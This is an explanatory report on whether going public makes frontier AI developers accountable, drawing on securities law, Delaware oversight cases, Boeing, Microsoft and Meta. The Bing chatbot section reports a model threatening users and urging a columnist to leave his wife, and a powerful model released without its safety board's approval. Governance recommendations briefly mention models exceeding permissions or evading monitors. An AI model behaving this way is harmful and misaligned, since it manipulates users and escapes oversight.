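# Does being a public company make a frontier AI developer accountable?

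## What a stock-market listing requires, and which AI developers are listed

A public company, also called a listed company, is one whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange. Of the firms that build the most capable AI systems, Alphabet (which owns Google), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have been public for years. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in 2026, as did SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which had earlier absorbed his AI developer xAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took the first steps towards a listing and then put it off.

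A company listed in the US has to publish its finances and risks, hold shareholder votes, and answer in court to investors it has misled. Private companies mostly avoid these duties. Congress wrote the core of these rules in 1933 and 1934, after the crash of 1929, to protect people who buy shares. It is much less clear whether the rules also protect people who own no shares but would suffer if an AI system did serious damage.

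### What changes when a company lists

A company usually lists through an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It must first file a prospectus, as part of a document called Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator that enforces disclosure to investors. According to Jia's *The LLM Public Offering*, the company must supply everything the form asks for, plus any other material information needed to keep its statements from being misleading. Information is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding whether to buy. A section headed "Risk Factors" must explain what makes the investment risky and how each risk affects the company.

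SEC staff read the draft and send questions, but the agency does not vouch for the final version. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". The SEC also does not judge whether the product is safe, so a company may sell shares in a very dangerous business as long as it properly informs buyers of the danger.

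For as long as it stays listed, the company must file an annual report, with accounts that an outside auditor has checked, and shorter quarterly reports. It must also report certain major events within about four business days, such as the departure of a chief executive or a cyberattack on the company that it judges material. The list of events that require a report has no item for a product that turns out to endanger the public. Managers must also assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting, which exist to catch false revenue figures, and at large companies the auditor gives an opinion on them. Neither the assessment nor the opinion covers whether a model is safe to release.

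Investors can sue over false statements. If the prospectus contained a material error, investors who bought shares sold under it do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. But investors who sue over later statements generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. A company is harder to sue if it warned of a risk, so its lawyers have a reason to list every risk they can think of. The resulting documents are long and mix important warnings with routine ones.

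Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange also have their own rules, which normally require a majority of independent directors, meaning people with no significant tie to the company, and an audit committee made up entirely of them. Independent directors don't have to know anything about AI or safety engineering. Each year shareholders elect directors, cast an advisory vote on executives' pay and vote on any proposals from other shareholders.

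### Whom these duties protect

There are four ways a stock-market listing might restrain a company that builds something dangerous: disclosure, directors' duties, shareholders' votes and lawsuits, and the share price. All four are based on investors' interests.

Disclosure exists to help investors work out what a share is worth, but anyone can read the documents, and that is probably the most useful thing a listing does for outsiders. After a close reading of Anthropic's filing, the AI commentator thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals without it. Disclosure is limited, however, by materiality, or what matters to investors. A danger to the public clearly belongs in the prospectus if it could expose the company to a lawsuit, a fine or lost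 customers. The case for including it is much weaker if only the victims would bear the harm. Anthropic did tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). On thezvi's reading, the filing mentions such risk only briefly, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

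Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, these include a duty to try in good faith to monitor the company's central risks. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the interests of people the company affects, though only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Both duties apply whether or not a company is listed, but a listing adds more shareholders who might sue and more published information they could use in a lawsuit.

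Only shareholders can vote or bring shareholder lawsuits. Damages in an investor lawsuit go to investors who overpaid. In a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf against its directors, the money goes to the company. Someone injured by the product must rely on other laws, which also apply to private companies. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, gives two examples: Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the design and safety of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, while still private, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who said it had stolen their work.

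The effect of the share price is harder to judge, because it can encourage either caution or haste. Investors mark a share down when they expect the company to pay for a disaster, which hurts executives who hold shares and makes it more expensive to raise new capital. But they may also mark it down when the company holds back a product. Legal experts told NPR that commercial demands could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a potentially risky model. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held a stake worth about $23 billion at the end of the first day's trading, according to *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (Bond, 2026), and NPR puts the combined equity of the company's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion. Most of that wealth existed on paper before the listing, but its owners can now begin to sell, and they can see from the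 daily share price how much a decision has cost them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can release a model that will earn it $10 billion and that carries a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of harm to other people. Economists call such harm an externality: it falls on people outside the company and so does not appear in its profits. The expected harm is 1% of $5 trillion, or $50 billion. If the company's profit counts as a gain to society, the release leaves society $40 billion worse off on average. (Customers would gain something too, and that gain would have to exceed $40 billion to change the verdict.)

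If no court ever makes the company pay, its shareholders gain $10 billion. If courts take everything the company has, limited liability means shareholders lose only the value of their shares. For a company worth $500 billion, shareholders therefore have a 99% chance of gaining $10 billion and a 1% chance of losing $500 billion, an average gain of $4.9 billion. They benefit from the release even though it costs society $40 billion on average. If the disaster happens, about $4.5 trillion of the victims' losses go uncompensated.

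| Average result of the release | Company never pays | Company pays all it has |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, company worth $500 billion | +$10 billion | +$4.9 billion |
| Shareholders, company worth $1.5 trillion | +$10 billion | −$5.1 billion |
| Society as a whole | −$40 billion | −$40 billion |

The middle row's $1.5 trillion is roughly what Anthropic was worth at its offer price. At any value above $990 billion, a company has enough to lose that selfish shareholders would refuse the release if they were sure it would have to pay. So for the largest developers, limited liability is probably a smaller part of the problem than doubt about whether the company would ever pay. At $1.5 trillion, the release becomes profitable if the chance of having to pay after a disaster is below about two-thirds. For AI, the chance could easily be lower than that, because investigators may struggle to trace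 an attack or an epidemic to one company's model. The worst outcomes would also leave no courts to award damages, and thezvi remarks that Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

One reply to this example is that pension funds and index funds own shares in nearly every large listed company. They hold the AI developer, but also the banks, insurers and power companies that a disaster would damage. Even if the developer pays nothing for the harm, the release is bad for a fund that owns the same fraction of every company once more than a fifth of the $50 billion expected harm falls on the fund's other companies, because their losses then exceed the developer's $10 billion gain. On this argument, diversified investors have a selfish reason to want caution, and a listing helps by bringing them in as shareholders.

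The argument seems right, but it leaves out harm that doesn't affect a portfolio's value, such as the deaths of people whose work no listed company depends on. It also assumes that fund managers can see the risk from outside the company and have the votes to act on it. Unlike index funds, founders have the votes, and they hold much of their wealth in one company. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which should weaken their financial interest in the company's value, though it is unclear by how much.

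### Shares with extra votes

Founders keep control of a listed company mainly through dual-class share structures, in which some shares carry more votes than others. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and all other shares have one, a founder who owns 10% of the company has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else. That gives the founder about 53% of the votes, enough to elect every director.

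Dual-class shares used to be unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US IPOs in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, it was 15 of 31. Large investors have campaigned against the practice for years but keep buying the shares, perhaps because of their returns. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with dual-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Companies in heavy demand can insist on dual-class terms, so the share structure may not have caused the returns. Returns to shareholders are also no evidence about whether a company harms anyone else.

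A company is "controlled" if one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The exchange exempts such a company from having a majority of independent directors and from the usual independence rules for the committees that set pay and nominate directors, but its audit committee must still be independent. The usual defence of these exemptions, that a majority owner will watch the managers closely, is weak when the owner is also the chief executive.

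Anthropic counts as a controlled company because a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect a majority of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, which relays a CNBC report. The exemption for controlled companies is usually defended on the grounds that the controller is a majority owner, but the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic.

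### Who is listed, and who holds the votes

In December 2026 the main American developers stood as follows.

| Developer | Status | Who holds the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Listed | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold shares with ten votes each |
| Microsoft | Listed | One vote per share, no controlling holder |
| Amazon | Listed | One vote per share, no controlling holder |
| Meta | Listed | Founder Mark Zuckerberg has a majority through ten-vote shares |
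| SpaceX (xAI) | Listed June 2026 | Musk has a majority through ten-vote shares |
| Anthropic | Listed November 2026 | Seven co-founders have 50.1% of general votes; the trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | Private | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes directors |

Ordinary shareholders clearly have the power to replace the board only at Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic states in its filing, as quoted by Lichtenberg, that public holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

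SpaceX began trading on Nasdaq on 12 June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share. Its shares rose more than 34% that day. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the resulting value at around $2 trillion, while the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) puts it at $1.75 trillion. The figures probably differ because only one includes employees' options.

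OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying in an interview that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the date has since moved to the first half of 2027, and that OpenAI cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Safety may well be the main reason for the delay, but it is also a more flattering explanation than weak investor demand.

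### Hopes and doubts about the 2026 listings

Supporters of the listings argue that frontier AI developers have no other gatekeeper. Jia points out that drug makers need approval from a federal agency and telecoms providers need licences, while these developers have no comparable single regulator and have raised money privately, out of public view. Jia argues that an S-1 would compel "a legally enforceable accounting of how frontier AI companies actually operate" and of the risks they pose. Deutsche Bank's researchers, whom Cousins quotes, expect transparency to "finally illuminate the business models of the frontier model makers". That hope is narrower and more likely to be met, because securities law is good at exposing business models. Jia wrote before Anthropic filed, and the essay's optimism rests partly on the company's trust having a veto over decisions that conflict with safety, whereas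 the filing describes a power to elect and remove directors.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a different case that relies more on example than on law. On the day of the listing, he said that if his company can make the right choices on safety and still succeed commercially, others "will be inspired to do the same", which he calls a race to the top. He also promised to take as long as necessary to train and release models, and said the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The listing rules do not require him to keep this promise. If the founders and the trust intend to keep it, their control over the votes makes that easier.

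Outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters that day, Bond reports, protesters were chanting "Just ask the state to regulate".

Gill Whitehead of the Oxford Internet Institute made the sceptical case in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, published in May, when SpaceX had published its prospectus and Anthropic had not. Whitehead objects to the concentration of power through super-voting shares, exemptions from board-independence rules, and SpaceX's move to Texas, whose business court Whitehead calls director-friendly. Under a new Nasdaq rule, a very large newly listed company can enter the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, down from three months. Index funds must then buy its shares almost at once, regardless of its governance. Whitehead argues that all this treats "individual judgment" as "the appropriate final line of defence".

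Other critics worry instead that shareholders will have too much influence. The Los Angeles Times describes Anthropic as facing pressure from shareholders to wring profits out of a technology its own leaders call an existential threat. The two worries are somewhat at odds, because shareholders who cannot win a vote cannot force a release. Any pressure has to come through the share price, the staff's wealth and the company's need for money. On the need for money, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Anthropic signed those contracts as a private company and would have to pay for them whether or not it was listed.

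Whitehead reports that large investors, led by public pension funds, are lobbying for time limits on dual-class shares. Whitehead calls for AI regulation that takes these corporate structures into account, but concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper. Independent directors and one vote per share may be better than founder control, but they may not be enough to stop a company from risking other people's lives.

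## Boeing and Microsoft: safety failures at companies without a controlling shareholder

Boeing and Microsoft both give every share one vote, and neither has a shareholder with close to a majority. Outsiders hold most seats on both boards. The two companies are therefore a fair test of whether the ordinary governance of a listed company can stop dangerous failures.

Boeing's failure killed 346 people. Microsoft's failures in 2023 were far less deadly. Hackers linked to the Chinese state read US officials' email through its cloud service, and the company released an AI chatbot that soon produced threats and declarations of love. Boeing is the more informative case about directors because shareholders sued its directors and a judge set out in detail what they had allegedly failed to do.

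### Two crashes

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, is an update of a 1960s airliner, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some conditions the new engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and after a false reading it could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Prosecutors later alleged that two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about when MCAS could operate. The manuals for airline pilots omitted MCAS, and many crews did not know it existed.

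Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. A faulty sensor reading had set off MCAS on both flights.

According to the SEC (2022), Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, edited and approved a press release that the company issued a month after the first crash. The release highlighted the parts of an Indonesian government report that pointed to pilot error and poor maintenance, and assured the public that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". An internal review had already concluded that MCAS posed an "airplane safety issue", and Boeing had begun to redesign it. Six weeks after the second crash, Muilenburg told analysts and reporters that there had been no "surprise or gap" in the certification process, although he knew of information that called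 parts of the process into question.

Boeing's share price reached a record high at the start of March 2019, between the two crashes. The company was playing down the defect, so investors had little basis for valuing the shares lower. Weak disclosure kept the share price from acting as a check on the company.

In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and Muilenburg $1 million, to settle SEC charges that they had misled investors. Neither admitted nor denied the SEC's finding that they had been negligent. Boeing's penalty was roughly one day of its revenue that year. The SEC set up a fund to pass the money to investors who had been harmed, not to the families of the dead.

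### How the oversight duty developed

Delaware's courts did not always expect directors to look for wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the state's Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion had no duty to run "a corporate system of espionage" against their staff.

The Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, narrowed that rule in *Caremark* (1996). Shareholders of Caremark, a health-care company, alleged that its directors should have known of violations of a federal law against paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that a board must satisfy itself that the company has a system for bringing it timely information about legal compliance and business performance. But directors who do not know about the misconduct can be liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, which shows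 the lack of good faith that liability requires. Allen called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

The bad-faith requirement matters because Delaware also lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under such a charter, a shareholder who proves only that the board was negligent about safety recovers nothing from the directors.

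The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's standard ten years later. Justice Holland (2006) explained in *Stone v. Ritter* that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they fail in bad faith to oversee the company, even if they gain nothing personally. A shareholder can show this by proving either that the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. In both cases the directors must have known that they were not doing their job.

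*Stone* also shows how little oversight can be enough to protect directors from liability. Two fraudsters had used custodial accounts at AmSouth, a bank in Alabama, for a Ponzi scheme that deceived more than forty investors. AmSouth did not report its suspicions as promptly as the law required, and paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Federal regulators concluded that its anti-money-laundering programme "lacked adequate board and management oversight". The directors still won, because they had approved policies, given named staff responsibility for compliance and received periodic reports, and the shareholders conceded that no red flags had reached the directors. The ruling, as quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006), held that courts must judge good faith by the directors' efforts to set up a reasonable system and not by "second-guessing" after a bad outcome.

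For more than a decade afterwards, oversight claims rarely survived a motion to dismiss. The case that revived them concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream manufacturer that let listeria spread through its plants. Three people died in the 2015 outbreak. Inspectors had been finding problems since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons and a spider's web near the ingredients. The company had ten positive tests for listeria in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings record no discussion of them. The minutes mention sanitation only once, in September, when a manager said that a recent outside audit had gone well.

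Chief Justice Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, let the suit against Blue Bell's directors go ahead. He stressed that the company made a single product, which it could sell only if customers trusted it to be safe. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss the subject, and did not require management to pass on safety reports. Blue Bell pointed to its sanitation manuals and government inspections, but Strine replied that complying with food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

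The case also depended on whether a shareholder could bring the claim. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to sue. A shareholder can bypass the board only by giving specific reasons to doubt that a majority of directors could decide impartially. The lower court had found such reasons for seven of Blue Bell's directors, one short of a majority. Strine found them for an eighth, a retired finance chief. He owed his career to the chief executive's family, which had also led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a university building after him.

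Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors* notes that Blue Bell was privately held. A family had run the company for most of a century, and its board knew no more about listeria than Boeing's board knew about MCAS. So neither the duty of oversight nor the failure at Blue Bell came from being publicly listed.

### What the court found about Boeing's board

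Two large public pension funds, from New York and Colorado, led the derivative suit against Boeing's directors. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the suit (*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, 2021). She treated aircraft safety as "mission critical" for Boeing, as food safety was for Blue Bell, and found that the shareholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure described in *Stone*.

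Before the second crash, no committee of Boeing's board was directly responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but not aircraft safety specifically. The board did not regularly discuss safety at its meetings, and management was not required to report on it regularly. The reports the board did receive were occasional and dealt mainly with production and public relations. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, the shareholders accused the board of a misplaced focus on rapid production.

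The second kind of failure occurred in the months after the Lion Air crash, when the directors could no longer claim ignorance. They held their first call about the crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. In February 2019 they decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished. Zurn also noted that directors had publicly claimed the board did safety work it had not done, and she inferred from this that they knew what they should have been doing.

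Boeing's board would have passed most checklists for good governance. All the directors but Muilenburg came from outside the company, and they included a retired admiral and a former airline chief executive.

Zurn was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to accept the shareholders' account and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. That account was never tested at trial, but it rested largely on Boeing's own minutes and board papers, which shareholders can demand under Delaware law. The absence of safety from those papers is hard to explain away. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) told directors that the decision was a reminder to document their safety oversight in records they could give shareholders on request.

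The directors then settled for $237.5 million, which was very large for a suit of this kind but only about 1% of the $20 billion or more that the grounding of the MAX cost Boeing. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing. The settlement also required the company to add a director with expertise in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsman to hear staff concerns, and these terms probably mattered more than the payment.

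### The prosecution and the door plug

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the terms of their agreement. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the families of the dead, and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Prosecutors charged one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

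On 5 January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug so that others could repair some rivets, kept no record of it, and closed it without the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to train, guide and oversee its factory staff adequately.

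By then Boeing had made the changes that critics of its board had wanted. Directors had set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, and the settlement had added expertise and the ombudsman. Even so, in February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had required the FAA to appoint reported a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. The accident suggests that a board can have the right committee and still learn too little about what happens on the factory floor. It does not show that the reforms did no good, because they may have prevented other accidents.

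In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal that December. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the case if Boeing committed $1.1 billion to fines, compensation and safety improvements. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, over the objections of many of the families. He said he disagreed with the government's view of the public interest but had no power to overrule it. The prosecution ended with no conviction of Boeing or of anyone who worked there.

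### What the duty would ask of an AI developer

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so their directors owe this duty. Severe harm from a model seems at least as central to their business as listeria was to Blue Bell's. The cases suggest that the board should have records of roughly this kind:

- A committee charter that specifically covers catastrophic misuse of models and loss of control over them. A general remit for risk did not help Boeing's directors.
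- Minutes that show the board discussing safety on a fixed schedule and before each major release, including the questions that directors asked.
- A written rule on what management must report without being asked, such as the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, security breaches, cases in which a model exceeded its permissions, and objections from safety staff.
- A record of what the directors did about bad news. A board that reads that a model has evaded its monitors, and then does nothing, could be liable however good its reporting system is.

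Executives need such records too, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. A head of security who failed to act on a serious warning could be sued. Shareholders may find it harder to build a case than Boeing's did, because in March 2025 Delaware limited their right to inspect company records mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.

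The standard is not very demanding. AmSouth's directors avoided liability because they had policies, delegated responsibilities and periodic reports, even though the system failed. A developer could probably meet the standard with a few days of directors' time each year. Meeting it would still be useful, because directors would see evidence of danger and have the authority to stop a release.

The duty constrains directors much less when they understand the danger and go ahead. Holland lists three main forms of bad faith: acting for a purpose other than the company's interests, intending to break the law, and knowingly ignoring a duty to act. The release in the earlier worked example could profit shareholders while leaving society worse off on average. If the directors read the safety team's estimate, question the team, take advice, record the discussion and vote for the release because they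 believe it will benefit the company, and no law forbids it, they have not acted in bad faith in any of these ways. Courts do not normally second-guess a business decision that informed and disinterested directors make in good faith. Boeing's directors were exposed to liability because they allegedly did not monitor safety. The shareholders' case would have been far weaker if the directors had monitored it carefully and accepted a known risk within the law.

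Chancellor William Chandler made a similar distinction in 2009, when he dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages. The shareholders argued that the board had ignored signs of a collapsing market. Chandler held that the duty of oversight does not make directors liable for misjudging business risk, even disastrously.

Directors cannot, however, defend law-breaking by showing that it was profitable. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, after an explosion at one of its coal mines killed 29 people, Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". The reach of directors' duty therefore depends on how much safety law there is. Boeing and Blue Bell worked under detailed federal rules, while frontier AI developers have had far fewer. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest of these developers to publish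 a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. Directors who knowingly let their company ignore its own framework would now be in serious legal trouble. But the law lets developers decide much of the framework's content, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less.

This may understate the duty's effect, because directors may be reluctant to vote for a gamble once the odds are in minutes that prosecutors, injured people and journalists might one day read. That reluctance is probably the main way the duty restrains an informed board, and it is stronger in directors who care about their reputations than in those who sincerely believe the gamble is right. In AI, quite a few of the people in charge seem to believe that building dangerous systems quickly is better than leaving it to someone else.

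### Microsoft and the stolen key

Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts often look to Delaware's decisions but don't have to follow them. No court has examined Microsoft's board as Zurn examined Boeing's. The closest equivalent was a review by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the US government set up in 2022 to investigate major hacks.

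In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft tracks as Storm-0558 broke into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code used to verify users' identities, and used it to forge the credentials they needed. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021. But it had stopped replacing such keys by hand after a botched replacement caused an outage, and it had not yet built a system to replace them automatically. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw allowed it to open government ones too. The State Department discovered the intrusion, which Microsoft had missed, using detailed logs for which the department had paid extra.

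In findings published in April 2024, the Review Board called the intrusion preventable, described a "cascade" of avoidable errors, and concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". It found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, which makes it hard to attribute the breach to the hackers' skill alone. It also criticised Microsoft's public statements. In September 2023 Microsoft had said that the hackers probably took the key from a file left by a system crash. By November it had told the Review Board that it had no evidence for this, but it corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

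The Review Board urged Microsoft's chief executive and directors to take charge of the problem themselves, and to consider holding back new features until security had improved. In May 2024 Microsoft said it would tie part of senior executives' pay to security. Microsoft's board approved the details on 12 June, the day before the company's president, Brad Smith, was due to testify to a House committee about the breach. From the next financial year, a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend on cybersecurity.

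The directors also cut chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus for the year that was ending, at his request, from about $10.7 million to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1 million, mostly because of share awards, so the $5.5 million cut was a fairly weak incentive. The public criticism may have done more to get executives' attention.

### The Bing chatbot

Microsoft's other failure of 2023 concerned a frontier AI model. On 7 February it launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on a model from OpenAI, in which it was the largest investor. Nadella presented the launch as the start of a race with Google and said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had "made them dance". Within days users were posting conversations in which the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted or threatened them. In one long exchange with Kevin Roose,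 a *New York Times* columnist, its replies included declarations of love and urged him to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because long ones were more likely to go wrong. It began to relax the limit a few days later.

Microsoft had some warning that Sydney was misbehaving, because a user of an early version had complained about it on the company's own support forum in November 2022. Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve the release of powerful models. In June 2024 Roose reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that the test had used it and that the board had approved the test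 only afterwards.

OpenAI's management also appears not to have told the company's independent directors about the India test. *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that they heard about it from an employee. The episode later became one of their reasons for distrusting Altman, whom they dismissed in November 2023.

The harm was slight, since a rude chatbot with access to a search engine could do little damage, but the way it was released is more worrying. Two companies had agreed that a body would check powerful models before release, yet one released a model without that check, and the other's directors found out by chance. If companies skip such a check under mild competitive pressure when little is at stake, they are unlikely to keep to it under the much stronger pressure of recent years.

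### Who forced the corrections

Aviation regulators grounded the MAX. China's acted first, on 11 March 2019, and most of the world had followed by the time the FAA did on 13 March. Muilenburg had phoned President Trump on 12 March to say the aircraft was safe. Boeing's directors kept him as chief executive until December, by which time the head of the FAA had publicly rebuked the company for pushing an unrealistic timetable and Boeing had announced a halt to production. After the door-plug failure, the FAA again imposed the most costly measure, capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month.

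Shareholders had the votes to act sooner. At the annual meeting seven weeks after the second crash, they re-elected the whole board, and only about a third of votes backed a proposal to separate the jobs of chair and chief executive. A year later a similar proposal won a narrow majority, but every director again kept their seat. Shareholders achieved more through a lawsuit, which they settled in return for the changes to Boeing's board and a place for staff to take their concerns. By then the MAX was flying again, after a grounding of 20 months.

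Boeing's share price put pressure on the company only after regulators had made the defect expensive. Microsoft faced almost no such pressure. It was worth more than $3 trillion when the Review Board's findings appeared, and more still when Smith testified ten weeks later. The correction at Microsoft began when Senator Ron Wyden asked the government to investigate, and it gained force because the US government was the customer whose email the hackers had read. Users and reporters prompted the limits on Bing.

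In most of these cases investors reacted to a cost that someone else had imposed. Frontier AI has no close counterpart to the FAA, so a developer's shareholders might wait much longer for such a signal. The Review Board might have provided one after a serious AI-related hack. It could not fine Microsoft or demand documents, but its findings prompted the company to act when investors had not. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, who were then investigating the Chinese hacking of US telephone companies.

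## Meta: shareholder votes against a controlling founder

Boeing's shareholders could have replaced its directors but chose not to. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and develops the Muse AI models, outside shareholders have often voted against management and lost. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, has more votes than all of them combined.

### How a shareholder proposal works

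Under the SEC rule in force for Meta's 2026 meeting, an investor who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for three years could require it to print a proposal of up to 500 words in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. An investor with $25,000 of shares qualified after one year. Small shareholders can therefore file proposals, and Meta has received proposals from orders of nuns, state treasurers and political campaign groups.

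The company may leave out a proposal that pursues a personal grievance, asks for something the company has largely done already, or concerns ordinary business such as pricing. A proposal about ordinary business can still be included if it raises a significant question of public policy, which helps proposals about AI. SEC staff used to review disputes over exclusion, but for the 2026 proxy season they mostly left companies to decide at their own legal risk.

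A vote on a shareholder proposal is usually advisory because state law gives the board, not the shareholders, the power to manage the company. A proposal that ordered directors to act would generally be improper, so filers "request" a report or a policy. At most companies, directors who ignore a majority vote may lose support when they next stand for election, but Zuckerberg can re-elect Meta's directors by himself.

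### Counting the votes without Zuckerberg

Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) lists about 342 million shares under Zuckerberg's control, nearly all of them with ten votes each. They make up 13.5% of the company's shares and carry 60.8% of the votes.

In one of the AI proposals at the May 2026 meeting, the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative campaign group, asked for an annual report on the risks to Meta and to "public welfare" from improper use of outside data in building AI. The board opposed the proposal, arguing that Meta already reviewed such risks and explained its practices. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the official count as 504 million votes for and 4,447 million against, or 10.2% support.

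Zuckerberg had 3,419 million votes. If he cast them all against the proposal, as the board recommended, other shareholders cast the remaining 1,028 million of the 4,447 million votes against it. They also cast all 504 million votes in favor, which was 32.9% of their votes (504 ÷ 1,532), so the proposal would have failed even without his votes.

The governance blog Mr. CorpGov made the same subtraction for every item on the ballot in *Meta AGM Results* (2026).

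| Proposal, May 2026 | Support, all votes | Support without Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on use of data for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
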